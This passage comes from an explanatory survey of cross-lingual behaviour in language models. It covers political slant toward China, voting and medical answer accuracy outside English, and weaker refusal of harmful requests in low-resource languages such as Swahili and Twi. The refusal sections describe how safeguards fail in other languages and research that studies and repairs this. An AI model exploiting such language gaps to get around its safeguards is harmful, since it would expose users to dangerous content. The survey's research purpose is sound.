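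Comparing a model only with itself cannot reveal this kind of slant. *Cross-Model Audit*, another page on the website, therefore compares different models in the same language. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn the results of many paired comparisons into a ranking:

probability that A's answer is more favorable than B's = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked as the model most favorable to China in both languages. The odds were about 40 to 1 that its answer would be more favorable than the average model's, which is a probability of about 98%. In the original paper, the older DeepSeek-R1 gave answers more favorable to China than GPT-4o's on 99% of the questions.

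DeepSeek V4 Pro's answers have much the same political slant in English and the national language, so it would score higher on a test of cross-lingual consistency alone than models whose English answers are more critical.

China requires companies to restrict politically sensitive content in their models, according to *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. The slant in DeepSeek's answers could therefore come from direct regulation as well as from its training text, and these comparisons cannot separate the two.

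### Differences of fact and differences of judgment

The judges in these tests had to decide which answer reflected more positively on a country, not whether either answer was true. Most of the questions were also evaluative, such as whether courts are trustworthy or a leader has done more good than harm. Even the answer to "Is China an autocracy?" depends partly on how one defines "autocracy".

An answer can become more favorable to a government by including a false statement, leaving out a true one, or weighing the same facts differently. In the Llama experiment, the version trained on scripted articles called China's local elections fair and praised the government's strict supervision. The version trained on unscripted news also called them fair, but mentioned that candidates need government approval. Whether elections are fair under that rule is a judgment, but readers can't make it properly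 without knowing that the rule exists.

The tests therefore show that models' judgments differ by language, but not how often their facts do. Measuring factual errors requires checkable claims. The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models* reports a test by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. NewsGuard gave five leading Chinese models ten false claims from state-affiliated media, and the models repeated the claims or failed to correct them 60% of the time. Ten claims are too few for a precise estimate, and failing to correct a claim is less serious than repeating it. But unlike the favorability tests, this one compares answers with known facts rather than with answers in another language.

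Relying on a government's text may make a model's answers about a president too flattering, but it can also make other answers more accurate. In a supplement to their paper, Waight and colleagues asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude Opus when children should receive particular vaccine doses, in the main languages of 59 countries. The official ages differ between countries. Among countries that did not follow the American schedule, models were more likely to give the official national age if most of the language's speakers lived in that country.

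The models often failed to make this adjustment. When a country's recommended age for a dose differed from the American one, they still gave the American age in 51% to 69% of cases, depending on the model, even though the questions were not in English.

### English as the baseline

The main comparison between languages measures only a difference. As a simplification:

measured gap = slant in the national language − slant in English

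The gap between the Chinese and English scores does not by itself show which language's answer is slanted. If zero means an even-handed answer, a gap of 3 could come from scores of +3 in Chinese and 0 in English, from 0 and −3, or from +2 and −1.

Critics can reasonably point out that English text is also slanted. A post on the blog flyingpenguin argues that the paper's criteria for state influence apply equally to American narratives in English sources, and gives the history of George Washington as an example. This argument challenges any reading of the findings about China that treats the English answer as undistorted, but it doesn't refute the findings themselves.

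Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) also found systematic evidence of slant in English. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, they had 19 models describe 3,991 politically relevant people in up to six languages. Each model then rated how positive its own description was. Descriptions in English, French and Spanish were relatively favorable to people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups, while those in Chinese were relatively favorable to supporters of China. These results are relative to the average of the six languages, because the researchers argue that no neutral ideological position exists.

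Waight and colleagues defend English as a reasonable point of comparison because it dominates the training data and models tend to use it internally. This makes English a model's default without necessarily making it neutral, but several parts of their design do not depend on the English answers being neutral.

The Llama experiment avoids this problem because it compares Chinese answers before and after the extra training. In the 37-country comparison, an English slant that was the same for every country would shift all the results in the same direction, so it could not produce a link with press freedom. But English text might be harsher about countries without a free press, which could produce such a link even if the national-language answers were all even-handed.

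To test this possibility, the researchers replaced English with Spanish and then with Chinese, using 30% of the questions. The pattern remained in all four models, except in Claude Sonnet when Chinese was the baseline. The Spanish result is weaker support than it seems, because Buyl and colleagues found that answers in Spanish and English had very similar slants. Chinese is a harder test, because the researchers expected Chinese text to portray authoritarian governments favorably, which would shrink the difference between the languages. A slant in English may therefore explain part of the measured gap, but probably not all of it.

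Answers in English also vary by model. Buyl and colleagues found that, in English, Google's Gemini was more favorable than other American models to people associated with progressive causes, while xAI's Grok was more favorable to people associated with national sovereignty. A researcher who treated Gemini's English answers as neutral would therefore find a different slant in every other language than one who used Grok's.

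Developers could close the gap between languages by translating every question into English before the model answers it. Waight and colleagues warn that a fix like this would remove only a visible symptom of institutional influence. It would also give everyone the slant of the English text, and outsiders would lose one of their few ways to detect political influence in a model whose training data they cannot inspect.

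## Voting and health information outside English

Officials publish the rules for voting, such as the last day to correct a ballot, and medical bodies publish guidance on many drugs and treatments. Researchers can check a model's answers against these sources more easily than they can assess its answers about whether a government deserves trust, which is partly a matter of judgment. A person who acts on a wrong answer about voting or health may lose a vote or take the wrong dose.

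### Election answers in English and Spanish

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), tested six chatbots on voting in ten US states. ISD is a nonprofit that studies extremism and threats to democracy. For each state, the researchers wrote 15 ordinary questions, such as "Can I vote by mail in Arizona?", and five leading questions about disputed claims, such as hacked voting machines. In June 2026, each chatbot answered every question once in English and once in Spanish, for 2,400 answers in total. All six chatbots could search the web.

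The researchers compiled a full answer to each ordinary question from official sources. A language model flagged possible faults in the chatbots' answers, and seven analysts then gave each answer one of four grades. A complete answer was correct, current and covered what the question asked. An incomplete answer was right on the main point, but a voter who followed it could miss a deadline, have a ballot rejected or be turned away. An outdated answer presented old dates or a changed law as current. An inaccurate answer contradicted the official answer in some other way, for example by inventing a required document.

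The table shows the percentage of complete answers to the ordinary questions.

| Chatbot | English | Spanish | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89 | 82 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84 | 60–64 | more than 20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 66 | 56 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64 | 50 | 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63 | 40 | 23 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61 | 38 | 23 |
| All six | 71 | 55 | 16 |

Subtracting the published drops from the English scores gives the Spanish scores for Grok and Claude, and the other published results narrow Gemini's Spanish score to a small range. One passage of the report gives the overall gap as 14 points, but its percentages imply a gap of 16.

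GPT-5.5's drop was 11 answers out of 150. The researchers asked each question only once in each language, so some of that drop may be chance. DeepSeek and Muse Spark each dropped by about 35 answers, far too many for chance to explain. Deciding whether an answer is complete takes judgment, and the analysts could see which language they were grading. To check for uneven grading, they compared 300 answers side by side, choosing the questions whose grades differed most between the two languages.

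The error rates probably overstate the problem nationwide, because the researchers favored states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or controversies. They also tested five of the six chatbots through developer interfaces, which may lack election safeguards that the public apps have. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* describes a partnership to show ChatGPT users reliable voting information, but the partnership began in the fall, after the tests.

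The gap almost disappeared on the leading questions. The chatbots refuted the false or misleading claim in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones. De la Fuente and colleagues think this is because journalists have already checked the best-known claims thoroughly. The chatbots may also have improved. Dugdale, Palta and Olavarría (2024) found that Google's Gemini called voter fraud "incredibly rare" in English but began listing ways to root it out in Spanish. In the 2026 audit, Gemini refuted false claims at the same rate in both languages.

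### What the errors could cost a voter

Arizona voters whose signature on a mail ballot doesn't match the one on file used to have five business days after Election Day to fix the problem, but a temporary law changed this to five calendar days. Every chatbot except Gemini gave the old deadline. For the election on Tuesday, November 3, 2026, that was Tuesday, November 10, instead of Sunday, November 8, so the ballot of a voter who waited until Monday to fix the problem would not have been counted.

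Chatbots often claimed that only a notary or a registered Minnesota voter can witness a Minnesota absentee ballot. Any adult US citizen has been able to do so since 2024, so a voter who knew no registered voters nearby might have given up unnecessarily. Muse Spark twice gave the election date as November 4, a day after the actual date.

Chatbots made such mistakes in both languages, but more often in Spanish. Outdated and inaccurate answers made up 12% of the English answers and 18% of the Spanish ones. Incomplete answers accounted for most of the gap between the languages, at 16% in English and about 27% in Spanish. Chatbots left out deadlines, gave partial lists of accepted documents, or failed to mention that a voter without identification may be able to cast a provisional ballot, which officials count once they confirm the voter is eligible. When asked whether people can vote by mail,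 they gave complete answers 77% of the time in English and 42% in Spanish. Some Spanish answers also translated election terms so literally that they confused polling places with county election offices, which could send a voter to the wrong building.

### Why Spanish did worse

Spanish is a high-resource language, but very little Spanish text covers signature deadlines in Arizona. Like the facts in ECLeKTic, state election rules are recorded mainly in one language. They also change between elections, so both the training text and the web contain old versions, which hurts English answers too. No chatbot gave complete answers to more than 70% of the Arizona questions, and de la Fuente and colleagues suspect that current information was hard to find. In Ohio, by contrast, scores ranged from 30% to 83% depending on the chatbot.

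Official pages in Spanish may be fewer or older than those in English. In an interview summarized by ISD (2026), de la Fuente gave a shortage of Spanish sources as a possible reason for the gap, which is plausible but still conjecture. The analysts sorted the cited pages by type of website and found a similar mix in both languages, with government sites making up 60% of citations overall. The type of website doesn't show whether a page was in Spanish or when officials had last updated it.

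The audit weakens some other explanations. Spanish answers were at least as long as English ones, so brevity does not explain the omissions. The gap between the languages was not clearly related to the share of a state's population that speaks Spanish. It also appeared where English answers were good. Pennsylvania had the most complete answers in English, at 82%, but only 57% in Spanish.

A more promising explanation is that chatbots sometimes don't search. Only a third of answers without citations were complete, and fewer than one in ten of those in Spanish were. On the leading questions, about 3% of English answers had no citations, compared with one in six Spanish answers. If chatbots also searched less often for ordinary questions in Spanish, that would account for part of the gap, but these figures aren't enough to estimate how much.

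de la Fuente and colleagues argue that the omissions do not come from a lack of knowledge, and that the gap is therefore unlikely to close by itself as models improve. One of their examples supports the first part. Utah asks mail voters for a four-digit identification number, but officials can still count a ballot without it by checking the signature. When the question was about this rule, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. In 36 answers to broader questions about voting by mail, only four explained it. The chatbots could find the exception but did not volunteer it. Still, a chatbot that had never found an exception would also leave it out, so omissions alone cannot rule out missing knowledge.

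### Medical questions in nine languages

*Better to Ask in English* (Jin and colleagues, 2024), an early study of health answers, tested GPT-3.5 and MedAlpaca, a medical model, in English, Spanish, Chinese and Hindi. According to Scientific American, the study used more than 2,000 questions like those the public asks about diseases, procedures and medications. The best answers were in English. Both models are now very old.

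*HealMed* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a better guide to recent models. It uses 1,000 English items from nine existing medical datasets, machine-translated into German, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese, Chinese, Thai, Swahili and Zulu. Two medical experts reviewed every translation. Fourteen models answered multiple-choice questions and judged whether one medical statement followed from another.

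Average accuracy was 2.1 to 3.8 points lower in German, Spanish and Portuguese than in English, and about 6 points lower in Japanese, Chinese and Thai. It was 15.4 points lower in Swahili and 28.9 points lower in Zulu. The gap differed sharply between models. For the five commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, average accuracy in Thai, Swahili and Zulu was only 1.9 to 5.5 points below the average for the other six languages. They scored at least 79% in those three languages, while no other model exceeded 60%. The three specialized medical models had gaps of 13.6 to 20.8 points, so medical training did not eliminate the gap.

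Ten of the models also wrote free-form answers, which a model judge scored from 1 to 5 on completeness, safety and three other criteria. GPT-5.4 averaged 4.31 in the six higher-resource languages and 4.35 in the three lower-resource ones. But across all ten models, 16.6% of Swahili answers and 22.5% of Zulu answers received a safety score of 2 or lower. Eight of the ten were open-weight or medical models, so these rates mostly reflect the weaker systems.

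The judge is the least reliable part of the study. Medical experts regraded 45 answers in each of three languages: Chinese, Japanese and Thai. They agreed closely with the judge in Thai, but in Japanese the judge scored answers 0.76 points lower than the experts did. Japanese answers had averaged at most 0.27 points below English ones, so grading alone could account for that gap. Chen and colleagues did not have experts check the scores in Swahili or Zulu, where the safety scores were most worrying.

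### When English is not the best language

Studies of high-resource languages often find little difference in medical accuracy between them. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions*, asked 11 models 150 yes-or-no questions, such as whether cranberries can prevent urinary tract infections. The models were correct 95.3% of the time in English and 93.8% in Chinese, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis* reports similar results across ten languages with 4,917 cases. The researchers built those cases from standardized medical terms and sentence templates, so they are much tidier than a patient's own description.

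Chatbot performance can differ even between languages with plenty of training data. In *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function*, nearly all the chatbots scored higher in English than in German on questions about doses for older patients.

The language that gets the most accurate answers can also depend on the model. Bashah, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Internet-Based AI Chatbots as Unregulated Digital Health Resources*, tested five chatbots on medical emergencies at the dentist's, such as severe allergic reactions. Overall accuracy was 93.5% in English, 92.9% in Chinese and 92.4% in Arabic. But ChatGPT scored 95.3% in Chinese and 92.1% in English, while DeepSeek scored 94.8% in English and 90.8% in both Chinese and Arabic.

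These differences are less certain than they might seem from the 27,300 answers Bashah and colleagues collected. The test has only 130 questions, and each chatbot answered every one 14 times per language. ChatGPT's three-point difference is therefore equivalent to about four questions. A different group of reviewers also graded the answers in each language, and one group may have been stricter than another.

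Chatbot advice can be contradictory even when average scores are similar. *Performance of large language models in neonatal resuscitation assessments versus healthcare providers* includes a question about how much fluid should follow a dose of epinephrine given to a newborn. ChatGPT answered correctly in all three English attempts but wrongly in two of three Chinese ones. DeepSeek was wrong every time in English and right every time in Chinese. A general rule to ask in English would therefore have worked for ChatGPT but failed for DeepSeek.

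### Measuring harm

Accuracy scores count all mistakes equally, but a few studies have counted dangerous ones separately. In *AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice*, Alomair, Alsuwayq and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot how people with diabetes should adjust their medication while fasting. They wrote 23 cases in English and Arabic and asked about each one twice, two weeks apart. Answers fully matched an international guideline about as often in English (76.8%) as in Arabic (77.5%), but more of the Arabic answers were harmful or contradicted the guideline (13.8%, compared with 8.0% in English).

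That difference of eight answers, 11 in English against 19 in Arabic, could easily be due to chance. It also varied by model. Gemini gave two such answers in English and eight in Arabic, while ChatGPT gave seven in English and five in Arabic. A separate safety rating slightly favored Arabic, averaging about 2.91 out of 3 compared with 2.86 in English. Time made at least as much difference as language, because about a third of the answers received a different accuracy grade when the researchers repeated the question two weeks later.

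Answers about mental health may be more sensitive to language. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* describes a 2026 study by Xu and Hu in which GPT-4o and Qwen 3 rated depression as less severe when prompted in Chinese than in English. The Chinese prompts also produced more stigmatizing answers. The comparison doesn't show that the English ratings were right, but a model that underestimates severe depression might fail to direct someone to urgent help.

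Test questions may understate the risks of ordinary use. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examines 400 real health conversations, 100 each from Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. The researchers rated 128 of them as high-risk. In 61 of those, ChatGPT gave incorrect or harmful advice, or left out necessary warnings. The study compared countries rather than languages, so it can't show whether these users would have been safer in English.

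### Omissions, old rules and false statements

The election audit found a larger gap between English and Spanish than *HealMed* did, partly because it also counted answers as failures if they left out deadlines or exceptions a voter needed. If only outdated and inaccurate answers had counted as failures, the scores would have been 88% in English and 82% in Spanish. That six-point gap is much closer to the two to four points in *HealMed*, whose multiple-choice questions cannot test for omissions.

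The health studies that measured completeness found little difference between languages. Alomair and colleagues gave answers an average completeness score of about 3.7 out of 4 in both English and Arabic. Wu and colleagues rated how thorough, precise and understandable answers were, and the only clear difference between languages within a single model was that DeepSeek's answers were harder to understand in English. Omissions may be less of a problem in these studies because the tests cover widely published medical advice, while election answers depend on exceptions that apply in a single state.

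Outdated facts are harder to compare. Election rules change on known dates, so the ISD analysts could tell an old rule from an invented one, but most of the medical tests only mark an answer right or wrong. *HealMed* also reuses older datasets, so it is poorly suited to detecting whether a model's medical advice is more outdated in Swahili than in English.

### Does web search narrow the gap?

Web search should help most with rules that have changed recently, but it did not remove the gap between languages in the election audit, where every chatbot could search. The audit did not test the chatbots without search, so search may still have narrowed the gap. Answers with citations were complete much more often, but this may be partly because chatbots search more readily when a question is easy to answer. In the dental study, DeepSeek still scored four points higher in English than in Chinese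 or Arabic with its search feature on.

Wu and colleagues gave models search results only for questions they had already answered wrongly, so the study can measure how many errors search corrects but not how many correct answers it makes wrong. Search can introduce errors because models tend to follow a source in the language of the question when sources conflict, as the WALDO experiment found. If a Spanish search returns an old page, the model may repeat its outdated information even when a current English page is available.

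### People who rely on one language

An incomplete answer is hard to notice because everything in it may be true. A voter who reads only Spanish cannot compare it with an English one, and may get less help finding a better source. On the leading questions in the ISD audit, 81% of English answers directed the user to official sources, compared with 69% of Spanish ones. In a separate test of nearly 1,000 answers, the States United Democracy Center found that AI platforms directed voters to their state's election website less than half the time.

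A bilingual person could switch to English to get a more accurate answer. This makes sense for a question about Arizona law, but medical guidelines differ between countries, so the English answer to a health question might be written for another country. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* reviews research showing that ChatGPT does not reliably give the right national advice on colorectal cancer screening. It also describes a chatbot that advised women in India on reproductive health in local languages. The chatbot lost points on a widely used health test because its dietary advice did not match a list of fish sold in the United States.

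## Refusal of harmful requests outside English

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with a violent crime. They do most of this training in English, and models often refuse less reliably in other languages.

### How models learn to refuse

Models learn to refuse harmful requests mainly in post-training. In direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, developers pair each harmful request with one reply that declines and one that complies. Training then raises the probability of the refusal relative to the other reply. With enough examples, the model also declines harmful requests it has never seen.

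A model that learned to refuse harmful requests in English will carry this over to Swahili only if it recognizes that a Swahili request is harmful and that recognition triggers a refusal. The model may have learned enough Swahili in pretraining to understand the request but still answer it, because most of its refusal training was in English.

Research since 2023 has repeatedly found weaker refusals in low-resource languages, according to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of the field. *LSR* (2026), a safety test for West African languages, cites a study in which training with human feedback cut harmful output by about 45% in high-resource languages but only 20% in low-resource ones. *MPO* (2025) found that three models preferred safe replies to unsafe ones less strongly in lower-resource languages.

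### Recognizing harm without refusing

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, investigated which step fails. They gave three open-weight models 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each of 23 languages. Ten of the languages each make up more than 1% of Common Crawl, and six (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba) each make up less than 0.1%. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model refused.

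| Model | Ten high-resource languages | Six low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5 | 70.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.6 | 28.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5 | 32.5 |
| Average | 87.9 | 43.9 |

The seven languages in between averaged 78.9%. GPT-4o mini was used to label which replies were refusals. Its labels matched those of human reviewers on 92.5% of 600 replies, but it mislabeled other replies as refusals more often than it missed real ones, so the true refusal rates may be slightly lower.

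The researchers then looked for signs of recognition in the models' internal states. They used the high-resource languages to calculate a "harmfulness direction" and scored every request by how far the model's state lay along it:

direction = average state for harmful requests − average state for harmless requests, scaled to length 1

harmfulness score = state for the request · direction

In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request had more than an 85% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, even in several cases where the model seldom refused. If a model could not recognize harm in Sinhala, for example, harmful and harmless Sinhala requests would get similar scores.

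The scores for harmful requests were lower overall in low-resource languages, which could explain the missing refusals. Suppose a model refuses requests that score above 6, and harmful English requests score about 10 while harmless ones score about 2. The model refuses only the harmful ones. If harmful Swahili requests score about 5 and harmless ones about 1, the scores still separate the two groups, but the model answers both. Consistent with this, artificially raising the score increased refusals in low-resource languages, though it took a larger increase than in high-resource ones. Some harmful requests were still not refused, so a low score can't be the only cause.

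Aziz and colleagues used this finding to develop a method that improves refusals without retraining the model. A small classifier reads the model's internal state and steers it toward refusing requests classified as harmful and answering the rest. The classifier is trained mainly on high-resource languages, plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. The researchers scored each method by subtracting the refusal rate for harmless requests from the rate for harmful ones. In the low-resource languages, unmodified models refused 9.8% of harmless requests and scored 34.1 points. The new method raised the score to 54.5. Two earlier steering methods, given the same examples, scored 33.6 and 6.8, no better than the unmodified models.

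### Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) came to a bleaker conclusion about four African languages. Native speakers corrected machine translations of a collection of harmful English requests into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They then wrote a second version of each request that fitted local culture and usage but kept the harmful intent. The study tested Mistral, Llama, Qwen 2.5 and AfriqueQwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

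They report that harmful requests in these languages mostly retain less than 10% of the English refusal signal. This is easy to mistake for a refusal rate, but it compares internal states:

retained signal = (D_language · D_English) / (D_English · D_English) × 100

*D* is the average internal state for harmful requests minus the average for safe ones. A value of 100% means harmful content moves the model's state as far along the English refusal direction as it does in English. Zero means no movement along that direction, and a negative value means movement the opposite way. The table gives the results for the literal translations.

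| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 2.1% | −0.6% | −7.4% | 3.7% |
| Llama | −7.4% | −1.6% | 27.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 | −1.2% | 1.0% | −1.1% | 8.6% |

Eleven of the 12 values are below 10%, and the exception is Llama's in Swahili. Adapting the requests to local culture changed little, with Llama's value in Swahili at 27.7% and the others still below 10%.

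Oppong and colleagues conclude that the models represent the meaning of these requests but don't connect it to refusal. They point out that the literal and adapted versions of the requests produced nearly identical internal shifts. This is weak evidence of understanding, because a model that understood neither version could also produce similar shifts for both. A more convincing piece of evidence is that Mistral complied with one harmful Swahili request in coherent, grammatical Swahili, so it must have understood what the user wanted in that case.

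The study calculated the probability that a model would produce one of several standard refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or its equivalent in the language of the request. It does not report ordinary refusal rates, because the researchers consider language models too unreliable as judges of responses in these languages. The probability averaged 1.05% for literal translations and 1.15% for adapted requests, which the researchers interpret as a failure to begin a refusal in over 98.8% of cases.

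A low probability for a refusal phrase doesn't show that a model rarely refuses. The model can decline in other words, and a phrase made of likely tokens can still be unlikely as a whole. If each of ten tokens has a probability of 80%, the full phrase has a probability of only 11%. Aziz and colleagues measured refusal rates of around 30% for Llama and Qwen across six low-resource languages, including Swahili and Amharic. The phrase's probability also doesn't match the strength of the internal signal. Hausa had very weak signals in all three models, but its refusal phrases had an average probability of 3.6%, compared with about 0.2% in each of the other languages.

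The two studies' measurements of the internal signal also conflict. Half of the values in the table are negative, which means harmful requests moved the model's state slightly away from the English refusal direction. But Aziz and colleagues found that harmful requests in Swahili and Amharic tended to score higher than harmless ones. They used different requests and a direction based on ten languages instead of English alone. They also measured each model at the layer where the direction affected refusals most (layer 10 in Llama and layer 15 in Qwen), while the table is for layer 16. The choice of layer could matter for Llama but probably explains little for Qwen.

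Other research supports the view that the English signal reaches at least some low-resource languages. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) argued from tests in 14 languages that models use much the same refusal direction in every language where refusal works. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, and found that the English direction affected refusals in all three. Directions calculated from Bashkir or Tajik did not work reliably in any language tested. They lined up with the English direction, but at different layers from the one where the researchers had extracted it, so measuring a single layer can miss a signal present in others.

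The near-zero values for African languages may therefore partly reflect where and how the researchers measured. But none of the studies with more positive results included Twi or Hausa, and a model may not detect harm at all in those languages. Oppong and colleagues also warn that poor tokenization, especially in Amharic, may distort the model's internal states before the stage that determines whether it refuses.

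### RefusEU: training in one language or twelve

If models often detect that a request is harmful even when they fail to refuse it, training in more languages should help connect detection to refusal. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) tested this with RefusEU, a collection of harmful requests in 12 European languages. Each request comes with a refusal and a harmful answer, so the collection can be used directly for direct preference optimization (DPO).

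To isolate the effect of the new training, the researchers started from versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B whose refusals other developers had removed. They retrained both models on four mixtures of languages and tested them on 1,400 new requests per language. The table shows the percentage of requests that received a harmful answer. The six high-resource languages are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese, and the other six are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

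| Languages in the training data | Examples | 8B, high-resource | 8B, other six | 70B, high-resource | 70B, other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 0 | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| Six high-resource | 17,334 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| All 12 | 34,668 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

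English examples alone restored most refusals in every language, but the larger model still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of Slovenian requests and 13.5% of Slovak ones. Training on all 12 languages reduced these figures to 1.5% and 0.7%, and lowered the average across all languages from 5.1% to 0.5%.

The smaller 8B model gave slightly fewer harmful answers after training on English alone (2.5% on average) than after training on all 12 languages (3.5%). The paper's text describes the 12-language mixture as the best for both models, but its figures support this only for the 70B model.

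The comparison between 12-language and English-only training mixes two changes, because the 12-language training also used 12 times as many examples. A run with about 35,000 English examples would have shown how much the extra languages contributed. The intermediate mixture suggests that they mattered. It used six times as many examples as the English-only training, all from high-resource languages, but reduced harmful answers in the other six languages only from 9.1% to 5.2%. The large drop came when the training included those six languages.

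The training language made a clear difference when the number of examples was the same. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* also gives results for versions of the 8B model trained on one language each. Across the 12 test languages, the version trained in English gave harmful answers to 2.5% of requests, the French one to 3.5% and the Latvian one to 20.8%. The Latvian version complied with 8% of harmful requests in Latvian but 35% in English. Refusal training evidently carried over much better from English to Latvian than from Latvian to English.

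Some of the 8B model's safe replies were of limited use because they were not in the language of the question. After English-only training, the share of replies in the language of the question fell by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A Slovak speaker might get a refusal in English and not know why the model had declined. GPT-OSS 20B, the safest of the other models tested, gave harmful answers to no more than 2% of requests in any language, but almost always refused with the same English sentence.

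The 12-language training barely reduced the models' general knowledge. On Global MMLU, in 11 languages, the 70B model's score fell from 73.0% to 72.7%, and the 8B model's fell from 52.4% to 52.0%. Writing quality declined more. In a small test with 50 prompts per language, the 8B model wrote less fluently and less correctly after the training, mostly in the lower-resource languages. The 70B model usually became more fluent but made more language errors.

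### Llama's original refusals

The researchers also tested Meta's original Llama models. The original 8B model gave harmful answers to 2.0% of requests in the six high-resource languages and 18.5% in the other six, with rates of about 34% in both Slovenian and Latvian. Meta's safety tuning covered eight languages, including all six high-resource languages but none of the other six.

However, explicit tuning isn't always necessary, since the same model complied with only 2.3% of harmful requests in Polish. Size also seems to help, as the original 70B model's rates were 1.6% and 4.4%, a gap of about 3 points instead of 16. Comparisons between individual languages are approximate because models generated the requests separately for each language, so the Polish and Latvian requests, for example, are not exactly the same.

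*AI Safety Lost in Translation*, a study of English and Italian, gives another reason not to expect too much from bilingual training in small models. Most of the models were less safe in Italian than in English. Training on safe English answers sometimes failed to help in Italian and made some models worse. Training in both languages repeatedly worked less well than other fixes. Changing the models' instructions was generally more effective.

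### Models that are less safe in English

Commercial models don't all follow the usual pattern. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, collected 1.9 million replies from GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models to 315 harmful requests in ten languages. They tested 61 combinations of model and randomness setting, and gave each one every request ten times in each language.

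English had the highest rate of unsafe answers in 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. Since the same model can appear at several randomness settings, these 22 configurations represent only a few models. GPT models more often had their highest rate in Swahili or Javanese, as earlier research would predict.

The difference was large for Grok, which gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of requests in English but only 12.3% in Bengali. To check whether Grok understood too little Bengali to give a harmful answer, the researchers had another model look for signs of incomprehension in its replies. The model found them in only 2.2% of cases, and correcting for these changed the rates by less than one percentage point. The least safe language depended on both the model and the test. On a second set of requests, 22 of 53 configurations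 again did worst in English, this time including eight GPT configurations.

Most of the commercial models gave few unsafe answers in any language. Overall rates ranged from 2.3% to 4.4% for Claude, 4.2% to 6.6% for GPT, and 3.5% to 11.8% for Gemini. These rates are much lower than the failure rates of the small open-weight models, although the requests and grading differed. Several of the commercial models, such as Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, are small or outdated.

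### Garbled answers and unreliable judges

The measured safety gap between two languages can depend on how researchers count unusable replies. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests in each.

| Reply | English | Twi |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 90 | 40 |
| Incoherent text | 0 | 30 |
| Harmful answer | 10 | 30 |

The refusal rate is 50 points lower in Twi, but the rate of harmful answers is only 20 points higher. Counting every non-refusal as compliance therefore exaggerates the danger. However, a model can look safer than it is if only harmful answers are counted, because its garbled replies may become usable once the developer improves its Twi. Aziz and colleagues measured refusals, while Krasnodębska and colleagues measured harmful answers, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Tests in weakly supported languages can also confuse safety failures with basic grammatical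 ones (*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, 2026).

Native speakers who read the models' Twi replies for Oppong and colleagues found that AfriqueQwen copied parts of the request and inserted Bible verses. Qwen 2.5 sometimes answered Twi requests in French, Wolof or Yoruba. The researchers acknowledge that a search for standard refusal phrases can miss a refusal in an unexpected language.

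Model judges add another source of error. Zhang and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-5.2, with two human evaluators on 300 replies. The judge and the evaluators agreed on whether a reply was safe in 93% to 97% of cases, but native speakers took part only for Chinese, Thai and Bengali. For languages such as Swahili and Javanese, the check relied on Google Translate, which might turn a confused reply into a clear one or the reverse.

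### Harms that depend on culture and wording

A translated test can also miss harms that exist only in one culture. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, give the example of "banana", which people in Southeast Asia use to insult someone of Asian descent whom they accuse of adopting Western values. An English list of offensive terms would probably omit it, and so would a translation of that list.

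Zhang and colleagues tried to separate such effects from a model's general safety. Their statistical model comes from educational testing, where it separates a student's ability from the difficulty of each question. In simplified form:

probability of a safe reply = σ(*a* × [model's safety in the language − (difficulty of the request in English + general difficulty of the language + extra difficulty of this request in this language)])

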